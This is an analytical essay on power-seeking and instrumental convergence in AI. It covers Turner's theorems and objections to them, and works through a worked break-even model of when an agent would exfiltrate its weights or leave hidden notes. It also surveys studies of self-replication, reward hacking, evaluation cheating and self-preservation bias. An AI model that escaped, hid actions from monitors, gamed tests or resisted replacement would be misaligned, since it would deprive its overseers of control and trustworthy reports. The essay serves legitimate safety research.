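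It follows that, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, no single end state is optimal under more reward functions than all the others combined. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. Most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, because a dead player is stuck with one final screen while a living one can still reach thousands of configurations. Few of these reward functions resemble the game's real score. The result also depends on how much the agent values future reward. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward, so having more options afterwards makes no difference to it.

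Because POWER is an average, going to the place with more of it yields more reward on average across reward functions, but it can still be the wrong choice for most of them. In one example, an action leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, and another action leads to a place that offers only two of those three. The place with three has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of random reward functions and is a detour for the other two-thirds.

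An agent's power also depends on what it knows. Somebody could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about, not the best one that exists. Under this definition, an agent can gain power by learning, even if nothing in the world has changed. In their example, an agent faces five end states, two of them very hard to find. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy ones, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

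### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues limit their result to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. The result also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although developers choose rewards on purpose and some rearrangements are much more likely to occur than others.

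Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. If more outcomes require power than do not, most settings will lead it to an outcome that requires power. They show that this holds for any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utilities of outcomes, even if it does not always pick the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the prediction to trained agents only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This is a large condition, since a trained model need not have its reward as a goal.

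Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár address training more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent ends up with one of the many goals that fit the rewards it saw in training. Under some further simplifications, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown the first time it has the choice. This is closer to the question of interest, but it still assumes that the agent acquires one of those goals at random. Real training systematically favours some of them over others, and most of the dispute is about which ones.

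### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas arguments for catastrophe need a claim about taking power from people. An agent that seeks POWER only puts itself in a good position to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. An agent that values being shut down above everything else can even seek POWER by shutting down.

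He also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by rearranging rewards, because the agent acts on the values it has. His example is a man who can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first man was lucky to turn out decent. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that lead to harm, but doesn't make the first man any more dangerous. This argument is convincing for people with settled values. How well it applies to AI systems depends on how reliably training produces the intended values, and the theorem doesn't model training.

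The most damaging objection to the counting argument is what Thorstad calls the Dreamland Problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example with four end states, splitting shutdown into five raises the share of cases in which the best end state is a shutdown state from one in four to five in eight. This happens only because the modeller has divided shutdown into more states, without changing the agent.

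Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead recognise that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do. The second option seems far more plausible. It means that the three-in-four figure in the worked example comes as much from how the world is described as from anything about agents, though it doesn't show that agents would accept shutdown.

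In the 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that such models describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but represent its thinking with basic reinforcement learning, which leaves no room for it to consider moral reasons. They also leave out the agent's designers, who will presumably try to stop it from overpowering humanity.

The closest thing to a reply predates the objections. Turner and colleagues accepted that designers try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. In what they labelled speculation, Turner and Tadepalli suggested that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond the proofs and needs its own argument. In a 2026 essay on AI psychology, Turner moves some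 way towards Thorstad's position by making convergence depend on how a system actually chooses.

### Random desires: Gallow and Tarsney

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He uses decision theory to work out which choices become more likely than chance. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources or self-improvement.

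The bias against chance is the least obvious of these. Suppose an agent has three options. One has a certain outcome, and each of the others tosses a coin between two different outcomes. If the value of every outcome comes from the same bell curve, averaging pulls the coin-toss options towards the middle, so they are less often the best of the three. The certain option is best about 37% of the time, compared with a third if there were no bias. The bias is small, and it would be hard to predict a catastrophe from it. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options for the agent, because it would have fewer others to deal with.

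Tarsney is somewhat more favourable to the convergence thesis. He works with finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices alternate with chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike, allows every pattern of preferences and almost never produces complete indifference. He measures a position by the probability distributions over outcomes, called lotteries, that the agent could bring about from there.

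In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with more. The choice isn't certain, because the lottery the agent likes best may be available in both. If the extra lotteries extend the smaller set in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent chooses greater power with probability 1. Tarsney also has a version that ignores which outcomes an agent can bring about and compares only the range of its influence. This lets him compare more positions but makes the agent's choice less predictable.

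Survival fits the simple case fairly well, because an agent that stays alive can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, so the claim that power is useful becomes uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but points out that they imply an agent offered more power in every direction will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

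But most real choices give up some possibilities in exchange for others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could solve this problem. With four outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and then gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it can pick a favourite, which it gets with probability 1/2, while each of the others has probability 1/6.

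| Agent | Expected utility if it can strike out one outcome | Expected utility if it can pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against its one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals cannot tell which position it would choose, so Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little, even though it contains some truth. Near-absolute power is the exception, because both agents benefit from being able to bring about almost any outcome.

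One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power would then mean disempowering others.

### When the goal is known to be capability

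The results about random goals apply when we don't know what an agent wants. A capability-maximising agent's goal is known by stipulation, so we can set the reward of each of the four end states to the capability the agent would have there. Shutdown scores zero, so the best end state is always outside shutdown, provided that at least one of the others leaves the agent able to do something. Thorstad's objection to rearranged rewards no longer applies, because this argument doesn't rearrange them. But the argument covers only agents with this stipulated goal, so it is no longer a discovery about agents in general.

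Tarsney's gaps disappear as well, since a known utility function ranks every pair of positions. The ranking depends on how capability is measured. An agent that cares about its single best skill and an agent that cares about the breadth of its skills could choose differently between the same two upgrades. Two other measures lead to different choices about Dreamland. If the world outside offers an agent eight states and Dreamland offers sixteen, an agent that literally maximises empowerment will go in, because 4 bits are more than 3. An agent that wants to be able to solve hard problems would have no reason to go in.

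*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, contains an older theorem that applies more directly. It models a universe divided into regions, with an agent that can move resources between them. On Thorstad's account of the results, an agent that is indifferent to a region will strip it of resources if doing so yields more value elsewhere, unless it has an even better strategy for taking them. If the agent's concern for the region is worth at most c, it will still strip the region once the gain exceeds c. This condition has the same form as the one for breaking a rule that an agent values at V. Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising, and notes by comparison that the welfare of coffee beans does not stop him from grinding them every morning.

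The theorem is no use for predicting the behaviour of agents that care about people. A capability-maximising agent cares only about capability, so c is zero for every region that does not contribute to it. The theorem takes as given what the agent must give up to seize resources, so it cannot be used to predict whether the agent would find seizing them worthwhile.

An agent that maximised its own empowerment would export things only to keep or extend its own reach, because empowerment counts only effects that the agent can later sense. A copy running on a distant machine that never reports back adds nothing to the original agent's empowerment, but a stolen password adds to it if the agent can use the password to reach new states.

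## When exporting capabilities would pay for the agent

An agent that wants more capability does not always gain by trying to export what it has, because the attempt may fail and the agent may then lose access it already had. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier work, have been too vague about how an AI would weigh such risks.

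### Carlsmith's prerequisites

Carlsmith defines a rogue AI as one that seeks power in problematic ways nobody intended. He sets out what has to be true of an AI's agency, motivation and incentives before it would go rogue.

Agency here means that the AI can search for plans, choose among them and carry them out, and that this planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. The AI must also keep to a plan long enough to finish it, and consider going rogue as one of its options. To consider that option, it must know enough about its situation to see how it could gain power and what it could do with that power.

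The AI must care to some extent about what happens in the world, over a period long enough for it to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers useful but would have no time to break into them. The AI's incentives must also make going rogue the rational choice, given everything it wants and all its options.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default, because companies want AIs that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business. He is less sure how far ahead they will look. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial argument for an AI that cares about the unlimited future. But an AI might come to care about it by accident, for instance if it takes harmlessness to include minimising harm in the distant future.

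A capability-maximising agent has, almost by definition, the kind of motivation that could lead it to escape, unless it cares only about the next few minutes. It could still lack the agency, since an agent that loses track of its plan halfway through will not escape. If it has both, the remaining question is whether exporting capabilities would benefit it.

Carlsmith explains the incentives with the example of an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system to steal about $10 million. She has to consider how content she is with her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money if she must live under a false identity to keep it (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), and how bad it would be to get caught (failure aversion). She also estimates that she has about a 50% chance of success.

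A capability-maximising agent has no inhibition about breaking safety rules as such, but it otherwise makes the same calculation as the employee. In place of job satisfaction, it weighs the capability it can expect if it stays, including any upgrades its developer has planned.

Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature on AI risk skips most of this calculation because it imagines an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure, and if it dislikes some methods, it can choose another. Even a slight preference for ruling the world would then be enough to make it try. When takeover is difficult, whether the AI tries also depends on the risk of failure, its inhibitions and its alternatives.

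He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have this kind of advantage if progress were extremely fast. But by then many slightly weaker AIs would also exist, and some would be working to keep the new one under control. There is no reason to assume that an agent deciding whether to leave a file on a shared server cannot fail, so the calculation has to include the downsides of failure.

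### A break-even example

Let N be what the agent expects from staying within its permissions, S the value to it of a successful export, F the value of a failed one, and p the chance of success. The export pays when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > N, which is the same as p > (N − F) / (S − F).

Suppose that staying put is worth 100 to the agent. A successful escape with its weights is worth 160, and a failed one is worth 0 because the developer shuts the agent down. Leaving useful notes for other agents is worth 110 if nobody notices. If somebody does, the developer deletes the notes and watches the agent more closely, an outcome worth 95 to the agent. These numbers and the variations in the table are illustrative.

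| Choice | Staying put | Success | Failure | Pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 100 | 160 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Escape by an agent that faces retraining | 20 | 160 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Escape, if breaking the rule costs the agent 10 | 100 | 150 | −10 | 68.75% |
| Notes | 100 | 110 | 95 | 33.3% |
| Notes, if discovery leads to shutdown | 100 | 110 | 0 | 90.9% |
| Notes, if breaking the rule costs the agent 10 | 100 | 100 | 85 | Never |

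If either had a 40% chance of success, the agent would leave the notes but not try to escape. The notes are also easier to hide, so they probably have a better chance of succeeding. Small exports therefore become attractive before large ones, and a developer should expect to see them first.

Repeated exports also give the developer more chances to notice, provided that somebody is looking. If an agent leaves notes every week and has a 90% chance each time of going unnoticed, its chance of getting through twenty weeks undetected is only about 12%.

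The order depends on a mild penalty for small breaches. If discovered notes lead to shutdown, the agent needs a 91% chance of success to make leaving one worthwhile, which is more than it needs for an escape. Shutting down every agent that leaves an unauthorised note might therefore deter notes, but an agent that has already left one and expects somebody to find it would have little to lose by trying to escape. Likewise, an agent that expects retraining to destroy most of what it values will attempt an escape even if its chance of success is only one in eight.

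If the agent loses 10 just by breaking the rule, leaking the notes can never leave it better off, because it could gain at most 10. The same loss only raises the threshold for escape from 62.5% to just under 69%. A modest respect for rules can therefore prevent small exports while doing little to prevent a large one, although an agent that minds leaking notes would presumably mind escaping more.

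Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control (shaping what an AI wants) from option control (shaping what it can do and what would follow). He thinks research has concentrated too much on the extremes, where an AI is either trustworthy with any amount of power or harmless however bad its motives are. Societies, for example, prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. With a capability-maximising agent, motivation control has already failed, but the developer can still tighten security, which lowers p, or give the agent more of what it wants if it stays, which raises N.

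The example would be misleading if the agent did not compare outcomes in this way, or compared them badly. An agent that puts its chance of escape at 80% when the true figure is 10% will make the attempt and probably get caught. The thresholds show when an export would be rational, but real agents may be less rational.

### Whether a copy serves the original

The value of a successful export also depends on whose capability the agent wants. If it only wants the capability to exist somewhere, any copy is enough, but a copy may not satisfy an agent that wants to be capable itself.

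Copies of a model are likely to share its long-term goals, but Carlsmith points out that each could be "selfish" and want power only for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist. Two such copies would both want "more capability for me", but "me" would refer to a different copy in each case. They might cooperate as long as each expected to benefit. They could also compete for the same chips, and each would know most of what the other knew. Someone who got hold of a copy could retrain it to want something else.

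Suppose a successful escape is worth 160 to the original if the copy stays loyal but only 80 if it becomes a rival. If the chance of loyalty is 75%, success is worth 140 on average, and the break-even chance of escaping is 71%, up from 62.5% when loyalty is certain. If the chance of loyalty is 25%, success is worth 100 on average, the same as staying put, so even a certain escape gains nothing.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats passing a goal to a successor as a kind of principal-agent problem, in which an owner must rely on a manager with his own aims. Humans who build AI face the same problem. An AI has the most reason to build a successor that is more capable than itself, but such a successor is also the hardest to check. The original AI may not fully understand its own goals, in which case it cannot specify them for anyone else.

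An agent that changes itself instead of building a successor may still fail to preserve its goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that if a self-modifying agent sometimes makes suboptimal decisions, its alignment with its original goal can deteriorate exponentially. Incomplete knowledge alone does not have this effect. The errors compound because each new version judges the next change by goals that may already have shifted. If every change preserved 95% of what the agent valued, twenty changes would preserve only about 36%. This weakens the argument that a capable agent will reliably protect its goals, since that argument assumes the agent makes no such mistakes.

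Selection would also act on the agent's copies, but only if they differed, for example because of further training or different saved notes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that copies better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference would replace the others. The copies that spread fastest might not be the ones that served the original agent best.

An agent that is unsure whether it can trust its copies has another reason to prefer small exports, such as a password or a page of notes. These cannot become rivals themselves, although someone who reads the notes might.

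### Leike's essay on self-exfiltration

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (September 2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that the most important question about a misaligned model was whether it could exfiltrate itself. Someone who controls a model can limit further harm after noticing a problem by taking the model down, restricting access to it or deleting it. Leike's rule of thumb was that developers control a model if it runs on their servers. If the model copied itself to another server, that server's owners might not respond in time, and copies are so easy to make that the developer would probably never find them all.

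Leike's essay separates getting out from surviving afterwards. A model needs skills such as renting computers and setting up copies only once it is outside. Leike expected these to be easier than getting out, because many more people can do them than could steal a leading company's model. He also separated ability from desire, since a model that can exfiltrate itself may not choose to, but its developer then depends on that choice.

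Leike thought an escaped model would probably be unable to compete with AI companies at building better models, so its abilities would become outdated. To improve itself, it would need a great many chips and world-class research skill, and it would have to solve its own alignment problem to be sure the improved version still shared its goals. He thought it more likely that the model would find a niche that covered its computing bills, perhaps through crime, and that a criminal might steal it in turn.

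Leaving would be a serious setback for a capability-maximising agent, because it would lose the research staff and data centres that could have made it more capable. But the developer may use those resources to build a new model and retire the old one. An agent that maximises only its own capability gains nothing from a more capable successor, so Leike's argument gives it a reason to stay only if it expects to receive the upgrades itself.

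Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that since 2023, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped their test environments and reached the internet. But these environments are much weaker barriers than the security around model weights, and a commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 forum discussion, knew of no sign that OpenAI had lost any weights. Another commenter compared escaped AIs to the computer viruses of the 1980s, saying they could do damage but couldn't improve faster than the AIs inside the companies, a view similar to Leike's forecast.

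The rule of thumb holds less well now that freely downloadable models are much more capable. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system unable to take its own weights might use distillation or substitute another model. An agent could leave its weights in place and send instructions, notes and tools to a downloaded model elsewhere. The developer would still control the original model, but not what the other model did with the material.

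Leike's concern would be misplaced if models had no goals beyond their current task, or if developers could reliably notice and stop a transfer as large as a set of weights. An escaped model that could not pay its computing bills would also do much less harm than he feared.

### METR's rogue replication model

According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed a loop in May 2023 that an escaped AI might follow, in which it earns money, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and so earns more. In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out its rogue replication threat model, in which copies of a model get outside their developer's control, acquire computing power, grow in number and evade shutdown. The process stops if any of these stages fails.

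METR later treated rogue replication and AI that dramatically speeds up AI research as the two main precursors of an AI takeover. But in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that agents on the current trend were very unlikely to manage rogue replication by April 2026. The model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. On a deliberately aggressive forecast, that task length would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication.

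An agent hiding from police and fraud investigators must carry out complicated operations very reliably. METR also observed that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long coding problems yet made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR warned that a breakthrough could make the forecast wrong. It did not assess whether the model would try to replicate.

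AI companies also began giving replication less weight. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released.

Later evidence has weakened part of METR's case. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hacked a server and set up a working copy of another model there in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. But they built easy targets without a real company's defences, so their result does little to resolve METR's main doubt, which was whether agents could survive determined opposition.

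High running costs would also make exporting capabilities less profitable, but they are a weak barrier for small systems. Air and colleagues put hardware rental at $1–2 an hour for the smaller models they tested and $5–8 for the largest, or roughly $700–1,500 and $3,700–5,800 a month. A modestly successful fraudster could afford either. The most capable models may need far more hardware, and a stolen server is useful only if it has suitable chips. Few servers on the open internet have them, so Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones that do is probably the main bottleneck.

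Easy detection would be a stronger objection, but copying a model looks much like ordinary AI work. Defenders can observe large file transfers and heavy use of chips in both. Each replication in the experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At that pace, the agents could complete at least 240 successive rounds before a typical company noticed, if they kept finding suitable machines.

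Agents may also have no tendency to replicate. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is good evidence about those models in those tests, but weaker evidence about later models that companies train to pursue long projects.

Setting up one more copy does not yet make a growing population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of N agents that work together to add members. Each attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same period, the group loses a fraction μ of its members to detection, shutdown or lack of money. On average it grows only when

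κ × p(N) > μ.

If the agents work separately, their chance of success does not depend on the size of the group. If collaboration makes a larger group more likely to succeed, there can be a critical size below which the group dies out and above which it grows. Suppose a success adds one agent for every two already in the group, and the group loses 10% of its members each period. The group then needs a success rate above 20% to grow. Ten agents with a success rate of 10% would shrink in number, while a thousand of the same agents with a rate of 30% would grow.

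Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy model and assume the loss rate stays the same as the group grows. If larger groups attract more attention, losses could rise as fast as skill, and there might be no critical size. They also count recruited agents and downloaded models as additions, so a group can grow without containing any copy of the agent that started it.

This makes escaping alone less attractive to an agent deciding whether to leave, because a lone copy may be well below the critical size. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework, recommends that organisations cap the number of agents and their total spending, which would help keep a group small. It also warns that nobody would have the authority to shut down a whole population once it was loose. The agent could avoid the gamble of escaping by using its developer's computers without permission, since it would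 not have to move its weights or pay for chips. METR has since studied such rogue deployments inside AI companies in a 2026 report, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*.

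## Experiments on whether agents treat rules as obstacles

The closest experimental counterparts to a capability-maximising agent are models trained with rewards for results and little or no weight on safety. Researchers have also put ordinary models, alone and in groups, into situations where breaking a rule would help them finish a task. When a model breaks a rule, the rule may have played no part in its choice. The model may also have reinterpreted the rule as allowing the act, or identified the act as forbidden and done it anyway.

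A capability-maximising agent would usually break rules knowingly, since it has to notice a rule to work out what it might lose by breaking it. Clearer wording therefore helps when an agent has misread a rule, but a capability-maximising agent would only use it to learn what to hide.

### Training that rewards only results

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. As Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on documents about them. Anthropic then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Models that took up cheating also misbehaved in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

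*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour included sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, and that three countermeasures worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to disobey. In separate work on inoculation prompting, Anthropic found that effective prompts can be hard to pick in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

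Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat in this version.

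The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Averaged over several tests, the Olmo models that had learned to cheat from documents misbehaved between 5.7% and 12.8% of the time. One of them misbehaved 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but 4% of the time in a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. In two of the four models, training on the documents had already raised misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began, so learning to cheat cannot be the whole cause. The effect of inoculation prompting was also unclear, as some of the worst scores came from models that had received it.

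Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks without telling them that cheats existed. Both models discovered cheats and used them often. GPT-OSS found a way to replace the program that ran its tests with one that always reported success. But on the misbehaviour tests from Anthropic's study, both models showed almost no misbehaviour, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

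In another of their tests, which is closer to capability-seeking, the model had to speed up a calculation and could cheat by using more processors than it was allowed. GPT-OSS cheated more on this task as training went on, but mostly by working out answers before the clock started. In other unfamiliar settings, the trained models tended to try the first trick they thought of and then give up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and hardly any general drive for reward, because such a drive would have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a score to manipulate. They accept that longer or better training might have given a different result.

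Publication bias may also make the effect look more common than it is. A commenter on the post knew of several private attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching models to reward hack, which were not published because they failed. On this evidence, rewarding results alone can reliably teach a model to break rules in tasks like those it trained on. It may also produce a model with dangerous aims of its own, but that seems to depend on details nobody has identified.

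Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves by retraining their own weights, saving lessons in a memory, building tools, or reorganising the sequence of steps they follow. The methods tested choose changes based on performance and ignore safety. The researchers measured safety before and after the agents changed themselves, and then tried simple repairs.

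| What the agent improved | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by training on coding tasks it set itself | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory, by saving strategies from earlier coding tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence of steps, by keeping what scored best | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

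The attempted repairs were a short stage of safety training for the weights, an instruction to treat strategies saved in memory as references and decide independently, and a reminder in the sequence of steps to consider safety when combining answers. None restored the original level of safety.

The memory result is the most surprising because the agent's weights never changed. It had only read its own summaries of how to do programming tasks well. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for more than fifty rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started handing out refunds. Shao and colleagues also gave leading models invented histories of which actions had earned good ratings. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then repeated the highly rated actions at the expense of the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases, while none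 did so without the histories.

When Shao and colleagues offered agents popular software tools with malicious code hidden inside, the most careful model refused only 7.28% of them. Asking that model to check for safety first raised the figure to 69.0%. The agents had mostly overlooked the danger through carelessness, so these results are weak evidence of their attitude to rules.

These agents mainly became less likely to refuse harmful requests. That makes them more obedient to whoever is asking, but not necessarily more ambitious. The self-training result is still a reason for caution about optimising for capability alone, because safety declined even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Safe behaviour can evidently decline when training doesn't reward it.

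### Single agents under rules

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers models that had received ordinary safety training. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system while staying within a set scope and following set rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope or broke a rule to take a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems that were not the target or probed the scoring software for the answer.

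Every model cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the differences between models from the same company, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to detect cheating, which may have missed some cases.

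More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat. AISI infers that the details of training, including safety training, matter a good deal. This is somewhat reassuring, because a steady rise in cheating with capability would have suggested that capability alone makes the problem worse. However, a more capable model could do more damage even if it cheated no more often.

*Invitations to Search* (Mouzouni, 2026) tested how the wording of an agent's instructions affects its behaviour. Agents wrote small programs in a sandbox containing a planted file that made the test software report success without running any tests. All the instructions told the agent to respect all rules and access policies, and Mouzouni varied one other sentence. When that sentence described the task as a puzzle with possible hidden clues, Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the file in 59 of 150 trials (39%).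 When it described a capture-the-flag contest, a common hacking exercise, the figure was 34%. With neither sentence, it was zero. GPT-4.1 never looked for the file in 2,250 trials.

Mouzouni, who revised the paper in November 2026, warns against reading these figures as rates of rule-breaking. The detector flagged agents that named the file, whether or not they used it. In the two flagged trials for which he had full records, the agent wrote a correct program and reported the file to the user. No stated rule forbade looking. Claude found the file in 20 of 100 trials when told to check for hidden files, with no mention of a game, but in only 5 of 100 when told to compete and use every advantage. The agents seem largely to have followed a hint to search.

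Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for self-preservation, one of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each of the 1,000 scenarios had the same scores in both versions, but the model played the existing system in one and the proposed replacement in the other. A model showed self-preservation bias if it advised keeping the existing system when it played that system, but advised switching when it played the replacement.

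A model answering at random would show the bias in 25% of scenarios. Thirteen of the 23 models showed it in more than 40%, including GPT-5.2 at 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in 3.5%. Models playing the existing system often invented reasons to keep it, such as switching costs that nobody had mentioned. In one case, a model acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on every measure, then planned to argue for the old one by raising stability and integration costs.

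This resistance to replacement could be loyalty to an assigned role. When the same models played the newcomer, they argued for it, although it was not yet running and had nothing to preserve. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios as outsiders. Models playing the newcomer tended to agree with the outsiders, and those playing the existing system often did not, which suggests that the resistance is more than ordinary caution. But this result doesn't show that a model wants to survive when it isn't playing the role.

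Explicitly telling one version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement reduced its bias from 76.6% to 32.1%. In a separate variation, describing the new system as a further-trained version of the old one reduced the bias from 76.6% to 67.9%. An agent that valued capability regardless of which system had it would have favoured the better system in every version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to this in the main test, but when Migliarini and colleagues used real models and their published scores, it also agreed to be replaced by weaker ones. Its low bias may therefore reflect deference more than good judgement.

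### Groups of agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, but allowed them to write "ABORT" and explain the problem instead.

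Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Only the teams were told, in a single sentence, that a program would count as accepted if it passed the tests that agents could see. Vaid found that this sentence was the cause. When he gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

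After the first round, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two small open models were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

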